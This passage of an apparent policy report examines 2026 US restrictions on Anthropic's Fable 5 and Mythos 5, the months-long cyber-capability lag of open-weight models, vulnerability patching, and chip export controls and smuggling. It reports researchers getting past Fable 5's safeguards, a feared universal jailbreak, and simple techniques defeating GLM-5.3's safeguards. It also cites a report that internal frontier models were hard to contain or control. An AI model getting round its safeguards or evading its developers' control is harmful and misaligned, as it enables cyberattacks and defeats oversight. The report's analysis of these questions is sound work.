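The directive did not explain the security concern in detail. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Fortune (2026) confirms that officials feared others could do so too.

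Security specialists objected within two days. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media reported more than 100 signatories, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders, while attackers would carry on with other models.

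Fortune (2026) describes a parallel with the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and a cryptographer protested by printing the code on T-shirts for people to wear across the border. The comparison suits open-weight models better than Fable 5, because nobody outside Anthropic had a copy of Fable 5 to distribute, so outside users lost all access when the company switched it off.

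On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had since trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked ordinary programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, so that officials could test them before a broad release. OpenAI was also affected. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that it was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

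### What the order kept from attackers

If Anthropic's tests are right, the order did not delay attackers in the tasks that prompted it. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

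Anthropic was not neutral, because it wanted to sell its product again. But Stamos's letter made the same point, and the government lifted the order after a fairly narrow fix, which suggests that the original problem was narrow too.

A better case for the order rests on what the trick might have led to. Beneath its safeguards, Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5. A "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, would have given the public something close to Mythos 5, and no weaker model could have been a substitute for that. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos explains that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

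Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not address this worry. Its better reply is that testers, including the British and American governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. If someone found one, the company could block it or switch the model off.

The order was also poorly suited to this danger. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team could not. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

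In June, Anthropic argued that restricting a model takes it away only from people who follow the rules. The Next Web points out that supporters of open weights used the same argument a few weeks later. The article acknowledges that the two cases differ, because Anthropic was defending the sale of access to a model it still controlled.

### GLM-5.2 as a substitute

Zhipu AI (Z.ai) launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June and cited the order as proof that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 per cent.

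Zhipu cannot have built GLM-5.2 in response to an order issued the day before. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* says the company made it by modifying its earlier GLM-5. At most, the order changed the launch date by a few hours and gave Zhipu a sales argument. The launch is not evidence that American restrictions cause Chinese companies to build better models, but it shows that a downloadable alternative was ready when Fable 5 became unavailable. The share price suggests that investors expected some customers to switch, though they may just have liked the model.

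GLM-5.2 was not a close substitute for Fable 5 in security work. The American testing institute CAISI found it about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI's full assessment puts GLM-5.2 below Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic kept selling while the order was in force. A defender who lost Fable 5 and wanted the most capable replacement would have done better with Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 mainly suited people who wanted a copy that nobody could switch off, or one that refused fewer requests.

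Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July breach, reviewing more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, because it wanted a model that refused less. The case shows that strict safeguards can hinder defenders. It is not evidence about the order's effects, since the order had already ended and the refusals came from the closed models' own safeguards. The order may have made this problem slightly worse, though, because Anthropic made Fable 5's classifier stricter to get the order lifted.

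People disagree about how far one such success generalises. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

### How far open models trail in hacking

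For Mythos, the delay that matters is how long an attacker had to wait for a downloadable model as good. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis written with Jaeho Lee for Epoch AI and published on 16 October, measures something close to this. It uses a version of Epoch's index that concentrates on cybersecurity. The method is to take the best open-weight model's score and look up when closed models had reached about the same level. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

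| Model | Month | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Best closed models in October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3, Zhipu's successor to GLM-5.2, scores between a closed model from March and one from April. The lag was six to seven months measured to October, or four to five months measured to GLM-5.3's release in August. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

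In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, reached a similar answer by a different method. It tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from novice level to those that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. On a long simulated attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

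The follower was also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

None of this showed how quickly open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) announced that comparable models had "now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. But Epoch scored GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, so the announcement may have been slightly early.

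Zhipu had been cautious at first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, and only in controlled environments. This approach was much like Glasswing's, but Zhipu gave its partners far less time.

The clearest match was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to equal Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

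Somebody who could use only downloadable models therefore waited between four and seven months for an equivalent of Mythos Preview, depending on whether GLM-5.3 counts. Anthropic was not responsible for the whole delay. If it had sold access to Mythos Preview in April with whatever safeguards it had, some criminals would have got past them and others would not. GPT-5.5, only three points lower on Epoch's index, was on general sale by June. Criminals were delayed, though probably by less than the four to seven months, and they would not have been delayed at all if Anthropic had published the weights.

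The delay may have been even shorter for China's government. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, according to most assessments, China either already has such capabilities or will develop them in slightly less than a year.

### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing's partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious ones in their own software. Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and many companies rely on. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives these figures for the scan:

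| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that maintainers asked to see before anyone had checked them. Only 14 per cent of the reported flaws had been fixed. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 fixed out of 1,596 reported, or about 6 per cent.

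Schneier thinks there is "something fishy" about these figures and objects that Anthropic will not publish the details. Anthropic gives ordinary explanations. Developers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, and only six weeks had passed since the project's announcement. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies that fix their own code have been faster, with customers using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

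In May it was too early to tell how many of the flaws would still be open when attackers got similar models. But judging by the numbers, a few extra months seem to help a large company much more than a volunteer project, because finding flaws is no longer the slow part. A longer delay would help less than one might expect unless maintainers also got more people, money or automated help to write and test fixes.

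A flaw also remains dangerous after it is fixed, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show. They exploited the patch gap, the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the attacks worked on six recent releases. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal saved passwords. If AI helps defenders publish many more fixes, those fixes will also give attackers many more clues, so browsers and other programs need to update faster.

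So many new software flaws had been disclosed by late October that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), a long-time supporter of open models, regards it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as the moment when the risks of AI hacking began to materialise. The number of disclosures is an ambiguous sign, though, because it rises whether attackers or defenders are finding the flaws. Lambert's best guess is that more people were working to repair the internet's software, and that reports of overstretched emergency teams look like "the system working".

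In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's invitations with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. This may help smaller organisations, since few of them were among the original partners.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Epoch and AISI can compare only the models they know about. The November 2026 Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. If so, a lag of six to seven months understates how far open models trail the most capable ones.

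Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. The gap between that use and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights was a little over eight months, compared with seven months when counted from the announcement. The difference would be larger for a model that a company kept private for half a year.

A longer true lag makes the release explanation somewhat stronger. Developers of open models that closely follow public ones could learn from those public models through published results and possibly distillation, but distillation requires being able to query the model. A rival could still reach the same ability independently as training gets cheaper, or steal the weights. Anthropic responded to the Axios report by saying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

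Complete secrecy also gives up the main benefit of Glasswing. A hospital is safer if its software suppliers have a better model than its attackers do. If the company that trained a model keeps it in-house, attackers can't use it, but it won't help find flaws in the hospital's software unless the company decides to look for them.

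## States as suppliers of chips and money

Companies build the leading AI models, but governments strongly influence who gets the chips to train and run them. The American government decides which foreigners may buy the best chips, and the Chinese government helps pay for a domestic alternative. Both governments look a little like the patrons who armed rebels in Afghanistan and Syria, but much of what they do is closer to licensing sales or subsidising their own industry.

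### Why chips are the point of control

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, but a chip can be in only one place at a time, and very few companies can make a good one. Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on Dutch lithography machines to print the circuits, and much of the fast memory attached to the chips comes from South Korea. A government with influence over these suppliers can restrict the rest of the world's access to advanced chips.

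Developers also need enormous numbers of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading machines contain more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Answering requests from millions of users also takes large numbers of chips.

Someone who only wants to run a finished model needs far fewer chips. About 20 Nvidia H100s can hold Kimi K3. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, and no government could keep track of every batch of 20. Chip controls therefore mainly affect developers, and they affect individuals by delaying the models those developers release.

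### What China may buy

American controls on China began in October 2022, when the government restricted exports of the most powerful training chips and of chipmaking equipment, according to DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek*. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026) describes most of the later changes. It is a prepared statement to the Senate Banking Committee by David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute who wants tighter controls.

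| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| January 2025 | It moves the limits on Chinese companies into a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China |
| May 2025 | It stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule |
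| July 2025 | It allows the H20 again |
| December 2025 | It approves sales of the more powerful H200 |
| 31 May 2026 | It states that Chinese companies abroad need a licence for advanced chips |

The H20 has fast memory, which makes it useful for running models on a large scale. The H200 is much better than anything China can produce in quantity. President Trump said the American government would take 25 per cent of the revenue from H200 sales, a condition more typical of a licensor than of a patron.

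China had not received any H200s by April 2026. Feith gives two possible reasons. The Commerce Department had attached fairly restrictive conditions, and some officials in Beijing may have wanted Chinese developers to depend on Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer. If the second reason is right, China's government accepted a chip shortage to secure customers for Huawei.

The statement of 31 May addressed what seems to have been an accidental gap in the rules. From 2022, the rules covered Chinese companies wherever they were. After the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule without formally replacing it, companies in China still could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore apparently could. If Feith has read the rules correctly, Chinese companies had legal access to the most advanced American chips for about a year, although the president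 had repeatedly said they should not have it.

### Whether old chips are surplus

Selling H200s to China in large numbers would be more like keeping an old rifle production line open for export than selling surplus rifles. Nvidia's American customers have moved on to newer generations of chips, but Nvidia would still have to make more H200s to supply China, using memory and factory time that could go into newer chips.

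A developer can also overcome much of the disadvantage of older chips by using more of them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that one Nvidia B300 chip does the work of about 2.5 older H100s. A developer with 250,000 H100s would have roughly as much raw computing power as one with 100,000 B300s. It would use more electricity and have more trouble making the chips work together, but China has plenty of electricity.

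The number of chips sold therefore matters more than their generation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which also argues for keeping controls, calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Exports on that scale would have been a very large release decision, even though every chip was an old model.

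### Smuggled chips

Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate was about 660,000, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Diversion on this scale matters a great deal to China but very little to Nvidia, whose chips for 2026 alone are equivalent to about 23 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate.

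The range is wide because little can be observed directly. Criminal cases give more detail about individual schemes. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker and one of Nvidia's largest customers, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia. The charges have not yet been proven in court.

Nvidia long denied that anyone was smuggling its best chips into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dropped that denial before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, acknowledging that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The admission is credible because it embarrasses the company, but it does not support any particular estimate of how much was smuggled.

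Senators asked about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

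*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), makes the narrower claim that Nvidia never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or planned to. A company could truthfully say this even if many of the chips it sold ended up there. Huang also described Fleet Intelligence, software Nvidia has developed to help detect smuggling, and conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone.

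### Rented chips

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, the Gulf or even Virginia. Export law traditionally applies when an object crosses a border, and in a rental none does. The Biden administration issued a restriction on remote access in its last days, but the Trump administration withdrew it and had not replaced it by June 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before the Senate, would extend the controls to rented chips.

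This gap makes it harder to judge the allegation that Moonshot used restricted chips in Thailand, because renting them might have been legal. The Information's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* (2026) reported in July that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had opened a formal inquiry into whether Chinese companies like Moonshot were using advanced American chips. The department could add Moonshot to its Entity List, which would restrict the company's access to American technology.

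Renting out chips leaves the supplier with more power than selling them. A cloud company can identify a customer and cut off its access the same day, whereas a smuggled chip keeps working until it breaks. A government that wanted influence over Chinese developers might therefore prefer them to rent, provided that it required cloud companies to check their customers and report large training runs. Without that requirement, cloud companies would have little reason to refuse customers.

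### Chips for friendly governments

The United States comes closest to acting as a patron in its dealings with friendly countries. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models and security, and the government can support those it chooses with loans and guarantees. The aim is political as well as commercial, since the order presents the programme as a way to reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries.

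The best-known agreements are with Gulf states. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary deal that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42. The first approvals for local companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. If a GB300 has 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, each company could buy up to about 87,500 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for one of the largest AI data centres in China.

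Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the Bureau of Industry and Security monitors. These should be easier to enforce than the conditions on portable missiles, because a data centre is much harder to hide than a missile and inspectors can count the machines inside. The buyer also depends on the supplier for spare parts and, after a few years, better chips. However, counting the chips does not show who is using them. A Chinese company could rent computing time in Abu Dhabi while every chip stayed where the licence required.

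Unlike most of the clients that Moscow or the CIA equipped, the Gulf states are rich and pay for what they get. American consent still matters to them because no other country can supply equally good chips in those numbers. Without it, they could have bought some from Huawei, but China's own developers are already short of chips.

### What the Chinese state pays for

Some of the Chinese government's support for AI is well documented. In 2024 the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into the third phase of a national fund for the chip industry. In 2025 Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, announced a one billion yuan investment from funds backed by the city of Hangzhou. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in provinces including Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data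 centres that used Chinese chips. The evidence for these discounts comes from press reporting, and they subsidise domestic chips as much as AI.

Private money is important too. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) mentions reports that DeepSeek had raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. If those reports are right, DeepSeek, one of China's leading open developers, raised about a third as much in a single week as the state put into the chip fund.

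Chinese leaders have publicly backed open source. At the World AI Conference in 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging it. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* quotes a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences describing an arrangement in which "the government sets the stage, the market operates". The paper argues that Beijing cannot accumulate hardware as its rival does, so it compensates by releasing models, which developers around the world then improve.

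That account makes the releases sound more like government policy than the evidence allows. Official encouragement is documented, but it does not show that the state ordered Moonshot or DeepSeek to publish any particular model. Companies with few foreign customers have good commercial reasons to give their models away, and Z.ai's director of product has said so. The Chinese state also does not choose who benefits from an open model. A patron gives rifles to one rebel group to gain influence over it, but China's rivals can download an open model as easily as its friends can.

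### China's draft export controls

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, and mentioned AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself.

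The 23 are among 40 additions, which also cover biotechnology and solar power. The draft would prohibit 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibited exports include the core technology of large models trained on key national data and of agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure, which few companies would want to publish anyway.

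The exemptions matter more for open models. The controls would not apply to technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that a developer would still need permission to publish a new model containing a listed technology. Companies already have to register certain transfers pending the final rules. ChinaTechNews quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas.

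China's draft would give the government a say over the release of open models, which cannot be undone. It does not cover access through APIs, websites or apps, which a provider can stop at any time. The American order of June 2026 did almost the reverse, cutting foreigners off from two closed models while leaving developers free to publish open ones.

The draft rules appear to have had little effect on releases so far, since Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft came out. They could matter a great deal later. Until now, Chinese companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to publish their models, but a licensing system would let Beijing keep the most capable ones in China. Officials had already discussed doing this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July.

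### How much Huawei can supply

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest for AI. Cottier and Bye estimated its capacity from satellite photographs by counting the cooling units on each building and working out how much heat these could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. They estimated a total of 286 megawatts for four buildings with dense cooling, three of which seemed to be running. Using Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that these three held about 105,000 of its 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

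That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90 per cent interval is 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

China is short of chips more than of buildings or power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of all Chinese data centres at over 24 gigawatts, more than 40 per cent of the United States' 56 gigawatts, though much of the Chinese capacity is not for AI. The gap in AI chips is far wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

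Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei at 1 to 2 per cent of American production. The estimates may differ partly because they count foreign parts differently. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, but about 510,000 of them will contain memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled from abroad. Those include most of its more powerful chips, so they account for roughly 40 per cent of the computing power. A teardown also showed that TSMC had made the processors in the 910C. A good part of China's nominally domestic supply therefore still comes from foreign factories, and the stockpile will probably run out this year.

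Memory is likely to remain the main obstacle for some time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese manufacturers can supply in 2026, falling to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028, so Huawei would stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's output if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

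Chinese developers are nevertheless using more of these chips. DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train them.

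Training is the harder test, because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized on one job. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible, as well as leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about Huawei's systems. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese companies can already train large models without Nvidia chips, though not necessarily the best models.

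### Whether the controls bind or only delay

Feith argues that the controls are working, because executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek publicly complain about a shortage of chips, and smugglers go to great lengths to get them. The complaints and smuggling are good evidence that chips are scarce in China, but weaker evidence that scarcity keeps Chinese models far behind, since K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 within five months.

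By contrast, Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist quoted in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), thinks American restrictions forced Chinese developers to be "more creative and efficient". Chinese chips are also improving. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the speed at which they move data to and from memory rose by about 24 per cent a year between 2017 and 2025, which narrowed the gap with Western chips.

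Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls, in reply to a related claim that controls only drive China to build its own industry. This shows that Beijing would have wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls may still affect how quickly Chinese companies switch to Huawei, since a developer that cannot rely on buying from Nvidia has an obvious reason to switch.

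The formula for how long a smaller budget has to wait can roughly estimate the delay if we use computing power instead of money. Feith's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so three million H200s would have raised the total to about five million.

| Change in computing power | Compute needed falls threefold a year | Compute needed falls tenfold a year |
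|---|---|---|
| China loses the smuggled third | 4.4 months later | 2.1 months later |
| China gains three million H200s | 10 months sooner | 4.8 months sooner |
| A developer has a 25th as much as its rival | 2.9 years later | 1.4 years later |

These figures assume that every developer gains or loses in proportion, and that only computing power holds developers back. The last row contradicts the second assumption. If Huawei's share of chip production determined how far behind Chinese models were, the lag would be well over a year, but it has averaged about four months. Chinese developers also have Nvidia chips, learn from published research and may have distilled American models. No developer needs a whole country's chips for one training run, so a shortage probably limits the number of experiments they can try and customers they can serve more than it limits any single run.

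Even Chinese chips are already plentiful enough to train older models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip hours. Horinger could repeat that in about a day and a half if its chips worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's did. That assumption is optimistic, but not by enough to change the conclusion. This fits Toner's view that chip controls make more sense for limiting who can build the next frontier model than for containing a fixed level of ability. The controls may limit China's ability to build frontier models for some time, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

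Armed groups and individuals would not buy 100,000 chips anyway, so the controls affect them indirectly, through the developers whose models they download. If the controls delay Moonshot or DeepSeek by six months, people who depend on those companies' open models also wait six months longer, unless an American company releases an equally good open model first.

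## Where the comparison between rifles and model weights holds and fails

The most obvious difference between small arms and open-weight models is that inspectors can count rifles, as they can chips, but nobody can count the copies of a model's weights. Other differences also affect how they spread.

| Property | Assault rifle | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first one | A few million dollars, for an army that already has a factory | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model |
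| Cost of each copy | About $40 in a Chinese factory | Almost nothing |
| Can the holder recall it? | Sometimes, by seizing it or buying it back | Practically never |
| Useful life | Up to about 50 years | Overtaken within months, but never wears out |
| What each use consumes | Ammunition | Computing time and electricity |

### Copying and recall

The first unit can cost about the same in both cases. Mexico's army expected to develop and produce its own rifle for $4.4 million, and DeepSeek's training run for V3 cost $5.6 million. The difference comes with the copies. If the first unit costs F and each further copy costs c, the average cost of n copies is roughly:

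average cost = F/n + c

With the Mexican figure for F and the Chinese factory's $40 for c, 10,000 rifles cost about $480 each and a million cost about $44 each. The average can never fall below $40. For V3, c is close to zero, so 10,000 copies cost about $558 each, a million less than $6 each and a hundred million about 6 cents each. These figures are very rough, because the Mexican estimate already includes some production and DeepSeek's leaves out its research, but better ones would still show the average cost levelling off for rifles and falling close to zero for copies of V3.

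A patron that wants to arm twice as many rebels has to find twice as many guns, whereas a developer pays for training once, however many people download the model. Borders also matter much less for weights. Kalashnikov prices have varied enormously between countries, but Kimi K3's weights are free everywhere. They take about 35 hours to download on a 100-megabit connection, though getting the chips to run them is expensive.

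Governments can take back some weapons. Albania recovered many of the guns looted in 1997, and the CIA bought back some of its Stingers. Model weights are more like the know-how in a licensed factory, which the licensor can't take back. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* gives an early example. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent under $600 adapting Meta's LLaMA into a model called Alpaca. They then took it offline because of safety concerns, but the instructions for recreating it stayed public.

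Weights also only partly resemble manufacturing know-how, since a rifle licence is useful only to someone with machines and trained workers. Weights are a finished product, and people can copy them at almost no cost, whereas making another rifle takes a factory. But having the weights does not give the recipient the means to design a better model.

A government could still make a very large model harder to use. Most people who use K3 pay a company to run it, and a government could order companies in its own country to stop. The order would not affect people who have enough chips to run K3 themselves or who find a company abroad.

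### Useful life and ammunition

Guns can remain dangerous for decades. Much of Islamic State's arsenal dated from before 1990. Model weights can be surpassed much sooner, as when Moonshot published the weights of a better model 100 days after K3's.

K3 did not get worse in those 100 days, but whether an overtaken model still matters depends on what its user wants to do. A government competing with another government needs a model at least as good as its rival's, so an old one quickly loses value. A fraudster needs only a model that can fool the victim. Hacking falls between these cases because defenders gradually fix the flaws an old model can find.

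A rifle is useless without ammunition, so a supplier can keep some influence over a client after handing over the guns. Model weights similarly need chips to run, but this gives a supplier less influence because a chip can run a model for years, while a bullet can be fired only once, and because the same chips have many harmless uses.

Computing power does limit how much someone can do at once. At roughly $1,000 for each working attack on Firefox, GLM-5.3's user could afford a few attacks much more easily than a few thousand. Kembery (2024), in the dissertation *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, doubts that such limits will last. Kembery argues that existing AI rules are based on the assumption, called "Big Compute", that dangerous models need huge, visible data centres. Smaller models, and training spread across many ordinary machines, could make that assumption false. The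 largest models still need expensive hardware, but smaller ones can also be dangerous.

### The attempt to withdraw the Liberator

The closest small-arms parallel to published weights is a gun that people can download and print. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group that campaigns for wider access to guns, offered free files for the Liberator, a plastic single-shot pistol. According to WRVO's *After 100,000+ Downloads, Group With 3-D Gun Plans Goes Dark* (2013), people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, reportedly in two days, by the time the group withdrew them at the American government's request.

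The State Department argued that putting the files online, where foreigners could download them, amounted to exporting arms data without permission. Defense Distributed complied but sued, arguing that the rule violated its right to free speech. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), a Fifth Circuit panel voted two to one not to suspend the rule while the case continued, without deciding the free-speech question. The majority reasoned that temporary permission to publish would have permanent effects, since any new files "would remain online essentially forever", while the group would have lost its rights only for a time if it eventually won.

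Judge Edith Jones dissented, partly because many of the files were already widely available and the world was already full of small arms. She was in effect asking who would have had the capability without the release. The majority replied that the group wanted to publish many more files, including some for making rifle parts, and that the world was not yet full of people who could make untraceable guns with almost no skill.

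By 2016, controlling the Liberator files was nearly useless because other websites were still sharing them, but controlling unpublished files could have had some effect. The same is true of AI model weights, as the American government's late threats over K3 showed.

The federal restriction did not last. The State Department settled the case in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish, but another federal judge then blocked publication. New Jersey threatened to sue, and in November 2018 it criminalised distributing such files to unlicensed people in the state. According to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the group sold the files by post for a few months and returned to online distribution in 2020. It now screens its customers and excludes people outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

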